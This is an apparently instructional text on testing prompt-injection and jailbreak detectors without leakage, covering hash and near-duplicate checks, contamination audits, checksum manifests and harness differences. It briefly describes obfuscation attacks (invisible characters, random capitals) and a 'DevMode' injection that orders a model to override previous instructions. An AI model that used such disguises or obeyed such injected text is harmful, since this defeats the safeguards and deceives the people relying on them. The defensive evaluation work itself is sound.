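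A detector recognises an obfuscation attack by its characters, which normalisation can change. Oblakov and colleagues added 38,729 rows to their training data by disguising existing prompts, both harmful and benign, with changes such as random capitals, inserted symbols and invisible characters. Removing repeats within the training set using a strongly normalised hash would have deleted many of the examples that teach the detector about disguises. Repeats within the training set should therefore be matched on the raw text, but the comparison with the holdout should use the normalised text, because a disguised copy of a test prompt is still a leak. The detector should receive the raw text unless the finished product also normalises its input.

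When training data is compared with the holdout, a false match removes one training row, whereas a missed match leaves a test item in the training data. A missed match is worse, so fairly strong normalisation before hashing makes sense for this comparison, provided that someone reads a sample of the matches.

### A worked example

Suppose the holdout contains the benign prompt "How do I reset my router?" and the training data contain five variants of it. The full recipe in the last column deletes zero-width spaces, applies NFKC, lowercases the text, reduces each run of white space to one space and trims the ends.

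| Variant in the training data | Raw text | Lower case and single spaces only | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical characters | match | match | match |
| All lower case, with two spaces after "reset" | no match | match | match |
| A zero-width space inside "router" | no match | no match | match |
| A full-width question mark | no match | no match | match |
| "How can I reset my router?" | no match | no match | no match |

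The lighter recipe does not remove the zero-width space because Unicode does not class it as white space. The variant containing it looks identical to the original on most screens, so a person reading the two files would miss the difference too. The last variant differs from the original by one word, and no reasonable normalisation would make the two match. Finding edited or translated copies requires other methods.

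### Which side to clean

Removing matches from the training data rather than from the holdout keeps the test the same for every detector. It also keeps the test representative. The prompts that people copy most often are likely to be well-known attacks, so a team that deletes them from the holdout ends up testing on more obscure ones.

Exact repeats have to be removed before training. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a dataset for training language models, did this for about 62 million documents and applied the same exclusions to every model it trained. It reports 243 documents that overlapped with 517 benchmark items.

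A team that discovers the overlap after training can either retrain or score the detector without the copied items. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, took the second approach with a benchmark of Chinese legal and compliance questions. Hashing the normalised text reduced 3,663 prompts to 3,551 and found 28 harmful prompts in both the original training and test files. Chen removed the 28 from the test set and published results for both versions:

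| | Full test | Without the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 635 | 607 |
| Harmful prompts | 397 | 369 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 6 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 98.5% | 98.4% |

The detector caught all 28 copies, but this barely raised the score. A detector with a 98.4% catch rate would probably catch 27 or 28 of them without having memorised any, so the result isn't evidence of memorisation.

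Oblakov and colleagues also found copies of test prompts in their training data after training. They had used SHA-256 to remove exact duplicates within the training data, but this does not remove a row that occurs once there and once in the test set. They had separately compared the training data with the test sets, but the rules varied by stage, and the stage that supplied most of the data removed exact matches only if they were at least 40 characters long. Their later audit found 199 exact matches among the 1,964 test prompts of Aegis-2.0, a publicly available safety dataset, and 176 of these had real content. They could not have known before the audit that the copies barely affected the detector's F1, which was 0.8229 with the 199 prompts and 0.8230 without them.

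Very short texts can match exactly even when nobody has copied the test. On two of their Russian test sets, Oblakov and colleagues found only three exact matches, all two-word greetings. All 46 exact question matches in one part of the 1C:Enterprise benchmark were generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array". *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, removed training documents that matched longer test texts, but dropped very short test items instead because removing every matching document would have discarded too much training data. A safety team can also drop very short items before it freezes the holdout, since a greeting that every detector lets through adds little to an estimate of the FPR.

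The log should record the two row identifiers, the shared digest, the label, the source of each row and the version of the recipe. Counts of removed rows by label are also useful, because removing mostly benign rows changes the balance of the training data. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a small language model, logged the 23 training examples that its final overlap check removed, with a count for each benchmark. It calls the check an engineering control and "not a proof of zero contamination".

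Some teams tolerate limited overlap. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, AI agents choose training data for another model, and an audit blocks their selection only if at least 10% of the items match a benchmark exactly or at least 20% nearly match. If a team applied the 10% limit to the 400 attacks in the invented holdout, 39 copied attacks could pass. Near-matches may need a tolerance because they require judgement, but a program can delete exact matches automatically, so there is little reason to accept any.

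### Repeats and contradictory labels

The evaluator should also look for repeated digests within the holdout before freezing it. Most detectors give the same text the same score each time, so ten copies of a prompt provide only one observation. If the 100 benign prompts in the invented holdout included 20 copies of one greeting, only 81 texts would be distinct, and wrongly flagging the greeting would add 20 percentage points to the FPR.

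*Intent Laundering* (2026) found far more duplication in AdvBench and HarmBench, two lists of harmful requests, than in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study grouped similar items and counted each group as one, which is usually right for a test set too. In a random sample of real traffic, however, repeats show how common each prompt is, so the evaluator should keep them and report the number of distinct texts next to the number of rows.

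When several datasets contain the same text, the evaluator should keep one copy and record all of its sources. Damianakis and Psounis did this for templates and found that 556 of the 4,663 templates appeared in more than one dataset. A LODO evaluation can then leave a shared prompt out of training whenever it tests on a dataset that contains it. This would fix the problem in Fomin's evaluation, where a second copy of a test prompt could stay in the training data.

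When records with identical digests have opposite labels, any detector that gives the same text the same answer must get one of them wrong. Wang and colleagues found 34 normalised texts that were labelled malicious in one place and benign in another, and they excluded all 34 from scoring but kept them for auditing. This removed 34 texts from the malicious set but only three from the benign set, so most of the conflicting benign labels apparently came from records they had already set aside because the evidence for them was weak.

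Such conflicts can be much more common. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) compared pairs of vulnerable and repaired code from seven datasets after deleting all white space. The two versions were identical in 180,241 pairs, or 63.9% of those left after an earlier round of deduplication.

When texts with the same hash have different labels, an evaluator should first compare the raw texts. If they differ, normalisation is removing too much. For example, if it deletes invisible characters, a harmless text with an attack hidden in those characters would match the same text without the attack. If the raw texts are identical but came with different system prompts or documents, the hash should cover that context too. Otherwise, the datasets either define the task differently or contain an error, and a person has to choose the label or exclude the text before anyone sees the detector's outputs.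 The results should also report the number of exclusions, because removing disputed cases tends to make a test easier.

### Mirror's zero-overlap rule

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) shows how a hash check can change a project. Mirror is a method of arranging training data for an injection detector. It groups prompts by attack type and language, and matches the attacks in each group with benign prompts of similar format, topic and length. Corll compared detectors trained on this data with detectors trained on an unmatched baseline corpus.

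Hashing the content revealed 18.6% contamination between training and test data in the baseline corpus and 7% in an early version of Mirror's own corpus. Corll then changed the process to set aside the holdout first, and a program now checks before every run that no digest occurs in both training and test data.

The unequal contamination could have distorted the comparison. If both detectors had a clean rate of 80% and the two percentages applied to the attacks, contamination could have raised the baseline's detection rate by up to 3.7 points and Mirror's by up to 1.4, using the limit *c*(1 − *r*). The check therefore removed an advantage for the baseline that might have hidden a real benefit of the new method.

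The published scores do not measure the effect of the clean-up, because Corll tested successive versions on different holdouts:

| Version | Training prompts | Holdout prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | about 19,000 | 2,386 | 0.835 |
| v3 | about 19,000 | 1,875 | 0.918, then 0.926 after more cleaning |
| v5 | 5,000 | 524 | 0.921 |

F1 may have risen from v2 to v3 because the v3 holdout was easier or had a different mix of attacks and benign prompts. Corll treats the rise as the clearest evidence that better-organised data improve the detector, but also advises readers to interpret results mainly within each version. An experiment within v2 is a better test of how the data's organisation affects the detector. Detectors trained only on Mirror data had an average F1 of 0.837, against 0.788 for those trained only on the other data. To measure the effect of the clean-up, Corll would have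 had to train one detector with the copies and one without, then test both on the same holdout.

The paper does not explain how the program normalises text before hashing it. "Zero overlap" rules out identical copies, but readers cannot tell whether the check would have caught a copy with an extra space.

### Publishing hashes in place of data

Many datasets' licences forbid redistribution, and a holdout loses its value once developers can read it. Teams can publish hashes instead of the data. Corll released the code, specifications, content hashes and manifests, which are files that list the evaluation's components and their hashes. Outsiders can use these to rebuild the corpus from its original sources and confirm that they have the same rows. Chen released manifests with the hashes used for deduplication and the random seeds used for the splits.

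Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing*, use hashes to share annotations of copyrighted novels and other literary texts. They publish the annotations openly with a hashed version of the text. Researchers who own the text apply the same hash function to their copy and align the two hashed versions.

If a team publishes digests of its safety classifier's test set, other developers can check their training data for copies without seeing the test. If the team also publishes digests of its training set, anyone can recalculate the overlap between the two. This works only if the team publishes its normalisation recipe. It also depends on the team's honesty, because nobody can tell from a list of digests whether the team included every row it trained on.

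Plain hashes do not keep short or public prompts secret, because a developer can hash every public jailbreak collection and look for matches. An ordinary computer can hash a million prompts in seconds. The developer could then add the matching attacks to the training data, so the list of hashes would cause the leak it was meant to detect. A long, newly written prompt is much safer, since nobody can feasibly guess its exact text.

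A keyed hash prevents this guessing. The evaluator combines each prompt with a long secret key, using a standard method such as HMAC, and publishes the resulting digest. Without the key, nobody can calculate the digest of a guessed prompt, but this also means they can't check their own training data against the list. A public "salt", which is extra text added before hashing, does not prevent guessing because the person guessing can add it too.

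One compromise is to give the key to an independent party that runs the comparison and reports only the number of matches. That party should limit the number of requests, since a developer who submits one prompt at a time could work out what the holdout contains. The evaluator can also publish the key after the test so that outsiders can check the overlap. Publishing the key reveals any guessable prompts, so the holdout is no longer secret enough for another sealed test.

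## Finding near-duplicates that hashes miss

A hash check misses a copied prompt if even one word has been changed. To find such copies, an evaluator scores how similar each test prompt is to the training texts and examines the pairs that score above a cut-off. The common methods define similarity differently, so each one misses copies that another would find.

### Shared runs of words

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or characters. Containment is the share of a test prompt's n-grams that also occur in a given training text. A program normalises both texts, lists the n-grams of the test prompt, and looks each one up in an index of the training data.

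For example, "How do I reset my router?" has four 3-grams: "how do I", "do I reset", "I reset my" and "reset my router". The training text "How can I reset my router?" contains the last two, so the containment is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

Containment can find a test prompt inside a longer text, which a hash of the whole text cannot do. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) searched public training datasets for benchmark questions and found "When are hops added to the brewing process?" as a worked example inside a training prompt. The search also takes little compute, because the program looks up n-grams in an index instead of comparing every pair of texts.

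N-gram searches miss paraphrases and translations. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrased benchmark items escaped these searches but still raised scores. It also notes that two well-known overlap studies used different n-gram lengths and normalisation, so their results are not directly comparable.

Short n-grams match common phrases, while long ones miss copies with small edits. A prompt with fewer than *n* words has no n-grams, so a search for 8-grams would skip the router question. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) dropped a test prompt if more than half of its tokens (words or parts of words) lay in 8-grams shared with one training prompt. It used a separate exact-match check for prompts too short to contain an 8-gram.

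### MinHash and banding

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct n-grams that appear in either. The two router questions share two 3-grams out of six, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33. Unlike containment, it falls when one text is much longer than the other, so it is better suited to finding edited copies of about the same length, including those within the training data.

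The 464,092 training rows of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the Russian and English guardrail, form about 108 billion pairs. MinHash avoids comparing them all in full:

1. Turn each text into a set of n-grams, a step that the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* calls shingling.
2. Hash every n-gram in the set and keep only the smallest value, the minhash.
3. Repeat with 99 other hash functions, which gives each text a signature of 100 minhashes.
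4. Count the positions in which two signatures agree. This fraction estimates the Jaccard similarity.

The estimate works because every n-gram in the union of the two sets is equally likely to have the smallest hash value. The minhashes agree when the n-gram with the smallest value is in both sets, so the chance of agreement equals the Jaccard similarity (Schönhuth, 2023, *Finding Similar Items II*). With 100 minhashes and a true similarity of 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of 0.04.

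Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long, so the program divides each signature into bands, for example 20 bands of five minhashes (or "rows"). It puts texts with the same five values in a band into the same bucket, and only texts that share at least one bucket become candidates for comparison. This is a form of locality-sensitive hashing. Leskovec (2025) notes that it leaves few pairs to examine but can miss some similar ones.

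For two texts with similarity *s*, all *r* rows of a band agree with probability *s*^*r*. The chance that none of the *b* bands agrees is (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

In an example from *Locality-Sensitive Hashing (LSH)*, Castillo reduces the number of bands to 15, which gives fewer false candidates but misses more similar pairs.

| Jaccard similarity | Chance with 20 bands of 5 rows | Chance with 15 bands of 5 rows |
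|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The program can then calculate the exact similarity of each candidate pair. This removes false candidates but cannot recover pairs that never shared a bucket.

These settings work poorly for short prompts. The next table compares four training texts with "How do I reset my router?", using word 3-grams and 20 bands of five rows.

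| Training text | Containment | Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I reset my router?" | 50% | 0.33 | 8% |
| The exact question inside a 46-word message | 100% | 0.09 | 0.01% |
| "What restores my router to factory settings?" | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| "How do I reset my password?" | 75% | 0.60 | 80% |

The password question scores higher than the edited copy, even though it is a different request. Comparing character 4-grams ranks the two correctly, with Jaccard similarities of 0.59 for the copy and 0.52 for the password question, but the gap is small.

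Longer n-grams make the comparison stricter. *INFUSER* searched for overlap using 13-word n-grams and a Jaccard cut-off of 0.8. Changing one word in the middle of a text replaces 13 of its n-grams and pushes any text shorter than 129 words below that cut-off. The paper acknowledges that the search is insensitive to paraphrases and reports a second, looser scan. Most prompts are far shorter than 129 words, so this setting is unsuitable for a safety team.

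### SimHash

SimHash reduces each text to a short fingerprint, often 64 bits long. It hashes every word or n-gram to the same number of bits and keeps a running total for each bit position, adding one when the bit is 1 and subtracting one when it is 0. The fingerprint has a 1 wherever the total is positive. A light edit leaves most n-grams unchanged, so most totals keep their sign and most bits of the fingerprint stay the same.

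The number of differing bits depends on the angle between the texts' n-gram count vectors. Two fingerprints differ in about 3 of 64 bits on average when the cosine similarity is 0.99, and in about 9 when it is 0.9. The router question and its one-word edit have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so their fingerprints would differ in about 21 bits.

SimHash works best on long documents with small changes, such as web pages that differ only in a header. It misses paraphrases and short passages copied into long texts. Its advantages are that each fingerprint takes only eight bytes and that a program can find close ones quickly. If two fingerprints differ in at most three bits and each is cut into four blocks, at least one block must be identical, so the program only has to compare fingerprints that share a block. A prompt collection is usually small enough for MinHash or an n-gram index, so there is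 little reason to use SimHash, given its weakness on short texts.

### Embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The evaluator embeds the training texts and test prompts, finds the training vectors with the highest cosine similarity to each test prompt's vector, and has a person or an LLM check the matching pairs of texts. This method can find paraphrases, and with a multilingual model it can find translations. The method can miss a test prompt inside a long document, because the vector represents the whole document.

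Embeddings take more computation than n-grams because a neural network has to process every text. Storing embeddings for 736,803 texts takes about 3 gigabytes, at 1,000 numbers per text and four bytes per number.

The larger problem is that texts about the same subject also have similar vectors. Weerawardhena and colleagues compared several search methods on cybersecurity benchmarks:

| Benchmark and training dataset | Exact match | 8-grams | Embeddings | Embeddings confirmed by an LLM |
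|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-500 in Alpaca | 0% | 0% | 33.2% | 2.2% |
| CyberMetric-500 in Tülu 3 | 0% | 0% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| CTIBench-RCM in Primus-Reasoning | 83.1% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 74.9% |
| CTIBench-MCQA in Primus-Reasoning | 33.4% | 32.0% | 13.5% | 10.2% |

Many of the embedding matches were false. One paired "How do you prevent SQL injection?" with a request for a short article about input validation. But the LLM checked only some of the matches, so the last column may be too low.

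Primus-Reasoning's developers openly built it from CTIBench tasks, so the last two rows show how the methods perform on known contamination. On CTIBench-MCQA, embeddings found less contamination than exact matching. This may be because Weerawardhena and colleagues discarded pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95, assuming that exact matching had already found them. An evaluator who uses embeddings should therefore also keep the n-gram search.

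### Choosing and testing a cut-off

A cosine similarity cut-off from one study may be useless in another. Fomin reports a text similarity of 0.545 between different prompt datasets and 0.635 within them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, the closest match to the MuSR benchmark scored only about 0.4, and a manual review found no duplicates.

To choose a cut-off, an evaluator can sort the pairs into ranges of similarity, label a random sample from each range, and estimate how many real copies each range contains. The figures below are invented.

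| Similarity | Pairs | Copies in a sample of 50 | Estimated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 200 | 48 | 192 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 500 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,000 | 5 | 400 |

A cut-off of 0.8 would flag 700 pairs, about 70% of them real copies, but would miss about 400 other copies. A cut-off of 0.7 would find those too, but only 19% of the flagged pairs would be real copies. The lower cut-off may be acceptable for cleaning a large training set, where each false match removes one row. A published overlap rate needs the higher cut-off or a check of each match.

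LLM judges can do some of the labelling if the evaluator measures their errors too. The judge in *Soft Contamination* accepted at least 96% of the pairs the researchers had labelled as exact or equivalent, and at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Even this small error rate matters when duplicates are rare. If 1% of the retrieved pairs were duplicates, a judge with these rates would accept a set of pairs in which only about 15% were duplicates.

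Labelling cannot reveal copies that the search never retrieved. To check for these misses, the evaluator needs a positive control, which involves planting some test prompts in a duplicate of the training data that nobody will train on and counting how many the search finds. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) deliberately trained models on test prompts and used 3-gram overlap to confirm that the prompts were in the training data. Verbatim copies are the easiest to find, so finding them shows that the program reads the right files and normalises the test prompts and training data in the same way, but not that it can find edited copies.

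A better control includes copies that are progressively harder to find. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) planted exact benchmark questions, paraphrases written by GPT-4, problems on similar concepts, and examples with similar reasoning. For a safety classifier, the evaluator could plant prompts with one word changed, paraphrases, translations, disguised spellings, and injections moved into a different email.

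The evaluator should report the recovery rate for each kind of copy. If the search recovers 60% of the planted paraphrases and finds 30 unplanted ones, the training data probably contain about 50 unplanted paraphrases in total. This estimate assumes that the planted paraphrases are as hard to find as the real ones, which may not be true if an LLM wrote the planted ones.

The report should also give the overlap at several cut-offs, because a single high cut-off can hide similar examples. *StepGuard* compared the instructions in TS-Bench-Harm, one of its test sets, with 4,000 training examples. No instruction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with its nearest training example, but 25% had a similarity of 0.80 or more.

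### Stock phrases and attack templates

Ordinary phrases cause many false matches. The cross-dataset duplicates in Fomin's audit were common instructional phrases and email headers. Oblakov and colleagues, who built HiveTraceGuard-Pro, ran an extra scan of short items in one of their Russian test sets and found 11 with a containment of at least 0.7, all standard greetings or "lorem ipsum" filler. While assembling the training data, they tried a rule based on character 4-grams, but it removed 92–96% of the candidate rows, so they replaced it with one based on word 3-grams.

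False matches are especially harmful when they remove hard benign prompts, which resemble attacks by design. *Identically Trained Language Models* used an 8-gram rule that matched some short harmful prompts to harmless ones, but kept the rule because it was set before the data were examined. Oblakov and colleagues found that a stricter rule removed too many benign Russian examples that shared a topic with harmful ones. A detector trained on the remaining data could learn to flag the topic itself. An evaluator can reduce these errors by ignoring n-grams that occur in many unrelated sources and by reading a sample of the removed rows from each class.

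A match on a shared attack template is harder to judge, because the two jailbreaks may ask for different things. If the test is meant to measure detection of new jailbreaks, the match is a real leak. *Identically Trained Language Models* therefore removed a whole template if any of its prompts overlapped with the training data. This eliminated 18 of 114 templates and 46 prompts that the other checks had kept. But if a benign security article quotes the template, the match is false, because the article is not a copy of the attack and has the opposite label.

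Comparing whole documents can miss a shared template. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) used 4-grams to compare 311 malicious test texts with 1,342 training texts. The highest Jaccard similarity was 0.390, so the study counted no near-duplicates at its cut-off of 0.5. But both texts in the closest pair contained the same attack, an order to override previous instructions and become "DevMode". It appeared inside a paper abstract in one text and inside a list of symptoms in the other. The paper notes that its texts vary mostly in what surrounds the attack.

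As with hashes, the injected text therefore needs to be compared separately. After exact deduplication, the collection by Damianakis and Psounis still had 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Separating the templates from the specific requests left 63,529 templates, or about seven instructions per template.

### The HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit

In September 2026, Oblakov and colleagues published one of the most detailed overlap audits of a safety classifier. After training, they compared the test sets with all 736,803 message and metadata texts in their training data. There are more texts than training rows because a row can contain several. They counted a test item as overlapping if it matched a training text exactly or if its word n-gram containment exceeded a threshold (apparently 0.7).

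They also ran a positive control, planting test items in full and with 20% cut off. The full copies had a containment of 1.000, and the shortened copies had at least 0.70 in every test set. The search could therefore find both, although some shortened copies only just reached the threshold. The control did not include paraphrases, translations or disguised spellings.

Four test sets had substantial overlap:

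| Test set | Overlap | Score on the full set | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | Detection rate 0.999 | Changed by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 0.823 | F1 0.809 |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Detection rate 0.806 | Detection rate 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 about 0.51 | Changed by about 0.017 |

The removal rules varied. On Aegis-2.0, deleting only the exact matches did not change F1, so the table shows the result under the strictest rule, which removed every prompt with a containment of at least 50% and left 1,570 of the 1,964 prompts. The 1.4-point drop in F1 could come from memorisation, or the remaining prompts could be harder.

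All the overlap in S-Eval came from one category of jailbreaks, whose public templates appeared word for word in the training data. The detector had caught 99.6% of attacks in this category before Oblakov and colleagues removed all of it from the test. The lower score after removal does not isolate the effect of leakage, because the test no longer included that kind of attack.

The Russian injection result is the hardest to interpret. The detector missed only four of 4,417 attacks. Even if all four were among the 3,220 or so attacks with no overlap found, its detection rate on those would still be about 99.9%, so the copies found by the scan cannot explain the high score. But Oblakov and colleagues had used the repository behind this test set as a training source and disguised some of its rows to make training examples. Attacks outside the overlapping 27.1% therefore share a source with the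 training data, and some may have disguised copies in it. Oblakov and colleagues rightly say that 0.999 is not an independent estimate of how the detector handles new attacks.

The English version of this test set had an overlap of only 0.07%, or about three items, although it is a translation of the same 4,417 attacks. The scan compared words within one language, so a Russian training example could not match its English translation. An evaluator who saw only the English result would probably have concluded the test was clean.

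The detector caught 88% of the English attacks, about 12 percentage points below its rate on the Russian ones. This gap is weak evidence that it memorised the Russian text, because Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, another guard model in the comparison, had a larger gap, catching 73% in English and 89.4% in Russian. To find translated copies, an evaluator could translate the test set into each training language and repeat the n-gram scan, or search with multilingual embeddings.

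For most of the other test sets, removing overlapping items changed the scores very little. This is reassuring about those sets, but rescoring removes only the copies that the scan found, and the detector keeps anything it learned from those copies that helps with related prompts. Oblakov and colleagues did not scan their reserved test set after training, so its remaining overlap is unknown.

### Lighter checks

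In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used n-grams of 1 to 13 words to compare the training data of Tri-Guard, a guardrail that reviews an AI agent's planned actions, with tasks and tool descriptions from two benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm. Short n-grams overlapped, as they would in almost any two English texts, but none of 10 or 13 words did. Sun and colleagues take the lack of longer matches as a sign that Tri-Guard's results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation.

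The check does not support such a broad conclusion. They had used GPT-5.4 to rewrite the tasks collected for training, and rewriting tends to break up runs of ten words, so the search could easily have missed a task that originally resembled a test task. Their list of compared texts also omits the two templates that carry the injected instructions in the ASB tests, although the training attacks used injection templates from another benchmark.

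They report no positive control, so zero overlap shows only that the program returned no matches at the chosen setting. The data may be clean, or the program may have read the wrong field or normalised the two sides differently. If they had planted verbatim copies and the program had found them all, the result would be good evidence against long verbatim overlap in the texts compared. To rule out rewritten copies as well, they would have had to pass some test tasks through the same GPT-5.4 rewriting step, plant the results and search for them.

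*StepGuard* used embeddings, which are more likely than hashes to find rewritten tasks. In each benchmark, at most 0.3% of the test instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with any training instruction. For tool descriptions, up to 29% of the test examples in one benchmark reached 0.90. *StepGuard* does not report a positive control, so it is unclear how many paraphrases would score above 0.90.

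To test whether the similar tools affected scores, the researchers removed the 186 of 3,000 training examples that used a tool with a similarity above 0.90 to any benchmark tool, then trained a new model on the rest with the same settings. Average F1 over four benchmarks was 80.9 with the full data and 81.1 with the filtered data. Retraining is more informative than rescoring because the new model never saw the removed examples.

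F1 changed more on individual benchmarks than on average, falling from 78.2 to 74.6 on TS-Bench-Harm and rising from 86.8 to 91.0 on TS-Bench-Dojo. Each version was trained only once, so some of this may be chance, and a small effect of the overlap could go unnoticed. The retraining also covered only the first stage, whereas the final StepGuard model was trained on another 4,000 examples. Training both versions again with several random seeds would show how much of the 3.6-point drop on TS-Bench-Harm was noise.

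## Freezing the detector and recording checksums

After training and tuning but before the test, the evaluator freezes every part of the detector that could affect a verdict and records a hash of each, often called a checksum. These parts include the text and software around the weights, because changing either can change the verdicts even when the weights stay the same.

### What decides a verdict

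| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight file, including any added in fine-tuning |
| Tokenizer | The files that split text into tokens |
| Text clean-up | The code, and whether it is switched on |
| Input template | The exact text placed around the prompt |
| Length limit | The maximum number of tokens, and the treatment of longer inputs |
| Decoding settings | For detectors that write their verdict as text: randomness, maximum output length and accepted words |
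| Threshold | All its digits, and whether a score equal to it counts as flagged |
| Unreadable verdicts | The rule for scoring them |
| Code and libraries | Exact versions, numerical precision and hardware |
| Scoring script | The code that turns verdicts into rates |

The input template can matter as much as the choice of model. Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a detector and varied only its instructions. One version caught 11% of indirect injections at a false positive rate of 1.4%, and another caught 93% at 18.9%.

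Smaller details, such as which token a probe reads, also affect what a detector catches. Most of Fomin's probes read the LLM's activations at the last token of the user's message. A probe that read them four tokens later, at the end of the template, caught fewer of the injections in LLMail (29.1% instead of 71.4%) but more of the harmful requests in HarmBench (65.0% instead of 42.8%).

Cutting an input to fit a length limit can remove the text the detector is supposed to judge. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's template puts the safety policy before the conversation and, after the conversation, names the message to judge. Oblakov and colleagues warn that cutting the end of a long input removes that message, while cutting the start removes the policy. Fomin ran PromptGuard 2 on chunks of 512 tokens and kept the highest score. This avoids cutting but gives long documents more chances to be flagged. If each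 chunk of a benign document had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-chunk document would have a 9.6% chance of being flagged.

Some detectors write their verdict as text, and the scoring script can't always parse it. Oblakov and colleagues left such cases out when they compared 35 guard models. For most models this made little difference, but one model lost 421 of the 1,709 items in a dataset. They note that leaving these items out can raise a score but never lower it, compared with counting them as errors. For example, if a detector gives readable verdicts on 75 of 100 attacks and catches 70 of those 75, its detection rate is 93% when the unreadable verdicts are left out and 70% when they count as errors.

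Fomin also tried asking Llama to reason before answering, but on adversarial inputs every answer was cut off before it reached a verdict. The detection rate would be undefined if the evaluator dropped those answers, 0% if they counted as "benign" and 100% if they counted as "harmful". A sensible rule is to treat an unreadable verdict as the product would, so it counts as a flag if the product blocks a prompt whenever the detector fails to answer. Either way, the evaluator should report the number of unreadable verdicts.

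### Building the manifest

A paper's description of its settings is rarely a reliable substitute for a manifest. For example, Fomin's methods section gives the logistic regression's regularisation setting, which limits the size of the weights, as 1.0, but a footnote gives 0.1 for the main results.

An evaluator can build a manifest as follows:

1. Put every file the test will use in one folder, including files that the software would otherwise download while running.
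2. Write each setting on its own line of a plain-text file. Include the defaults, since a library update can change them.
3. Calculate the SHA-256 digest of each file and add a line with the file's name and digest.
4. Sort the lines and fix the character encoding and line endings, so that the same settings always give the same digest.
5. Hash the finished manifest. This one digest covers every listed file, because a change to any of them would change a line of the manifest.
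6. Deposit the manifest's digest with a dated third party before anyone opens the holdout.
7. Make the test program recalculate all the digests when it starts, write them to its log and stop if any of them differs.

A manifest for the invented detector, which gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, might look like this:

```
file  analysis-plan.txt        [digest 1]
file  environment.lock         [digest 2]
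file  holdout.jsonl            [digest 3]
file  input-template.txt       [digest 4]
file  normalise.py             [digest 5]
file  run.py                   [digest 6]
file  score.py                 [digest 7]
file  threshold-prompts.jsonl  [digest 8]
file  tokenizer.json           [digest 9]
file  weights.bin              [digest 10]
set   batch-size               1
set   hardware                 A100-80GB
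set   long-input               512-token chunks, keep highest score
set   numeric-precision        float32
set   threshold                0.8125, flag if score is higher
set   unreadable-output        count as flagged
```

The person who keeps the holdout supplies digest 3, so the developers don't need to see the file. The environment file lists the version of every library. A detector that generates its verdict as text would also need lines for its decoding settings.

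Corll's Mirror project automates most of this. One program records the hashes of the data sources, and another records the training configuration, hashes of the running software and the evaluation output. Corll also compiles the detector's weights into the program that runs it, so a single digest covers both.

The third party can be an independent evaluator, a public registry of research plans, or a timestamping service, which signs a digest together with the time. A commit date in the team's own code repository is weaker evidence, because the team can set it to any value. The deposited digest does not reveal the manifest, so a company can keep its settings private until after the test.

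### What a matching checksum proves

If the digests match, the tested files are the declared ones, provided the test program calculates the digests itself. Otherwise, the program could load another version while the declared weights sit unused on the disk.

Matching checksums do not show that the detector or its threshold was a good choice, or that the developers had never seen the test data. They could have trained on all 400 attacks in the holdout, then frozen the detector and published a manifest in which every checksum matched.

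The manifest also doesn't show when the team made its choices. The team could run the test, adjust the threshold and then write the manifest. A deposited digest proves that the manifest existed by the deposit date, which rules this out if the holdout was still sealed then.

A team could still get around a dated deposit by depositing digests for twenty detectors, testing them all and revealing only the best manifest. The keeper of the holdout can prevent this by accepting only one digest per test, or the registry can show how many digests the team deposited. Choices made before the deposit can cause a similar problem. Corll describes the final Mirror detector as the best run from a search over several settings. Hashes can identify that run but cannot show whether the holdout scores influenced the choice.

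### Freezing the test harness

The harness is the software that sends prompts to the detector, reads the verdicts and counts them. Oblakov and colleagues used two harnesses for HiveTraceGuard-Pro. One compared it with other guard models, and the other produced the team's internal results. Both used the same weights and the same prompts from their Russian robustness test, but the results differed:

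| | Comparison harness | Internal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests flagged, of 3,599 | 475 (13.2%) | 500 (13.9%) |
| Harmful requests missed, of 2,756 | 354 (12.8%) | 339 (12.3%) |
| Benign replies flagged, of 884 | 23 (2.6%) | 38 (4.3%) |
| Harmful replies missed, of 61 | 10 (16.4%) | 11 (18.0%) |
| Precision on replies | 68.9% | 56.8% |

The two harnesses must have disagreed on at least 25 of the benign requests. The real number could be much higher, because a request flagged only by the first harness cancels out one flagged only by the second. Oblakov and colleagues make the same point but do not isolate the cause of the differences.

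Someone who compared figures from different harnesses could conclude that one detector was slightly better than another when the two were identical. The effect is largest on the replies, where only 15 more false positives and one more miss lowered precision by 12 points. On the invented detector's 100 benign prompts, a difference of 0.7 points in FPR is less than one prompt, but could still turn zero false positives into one.

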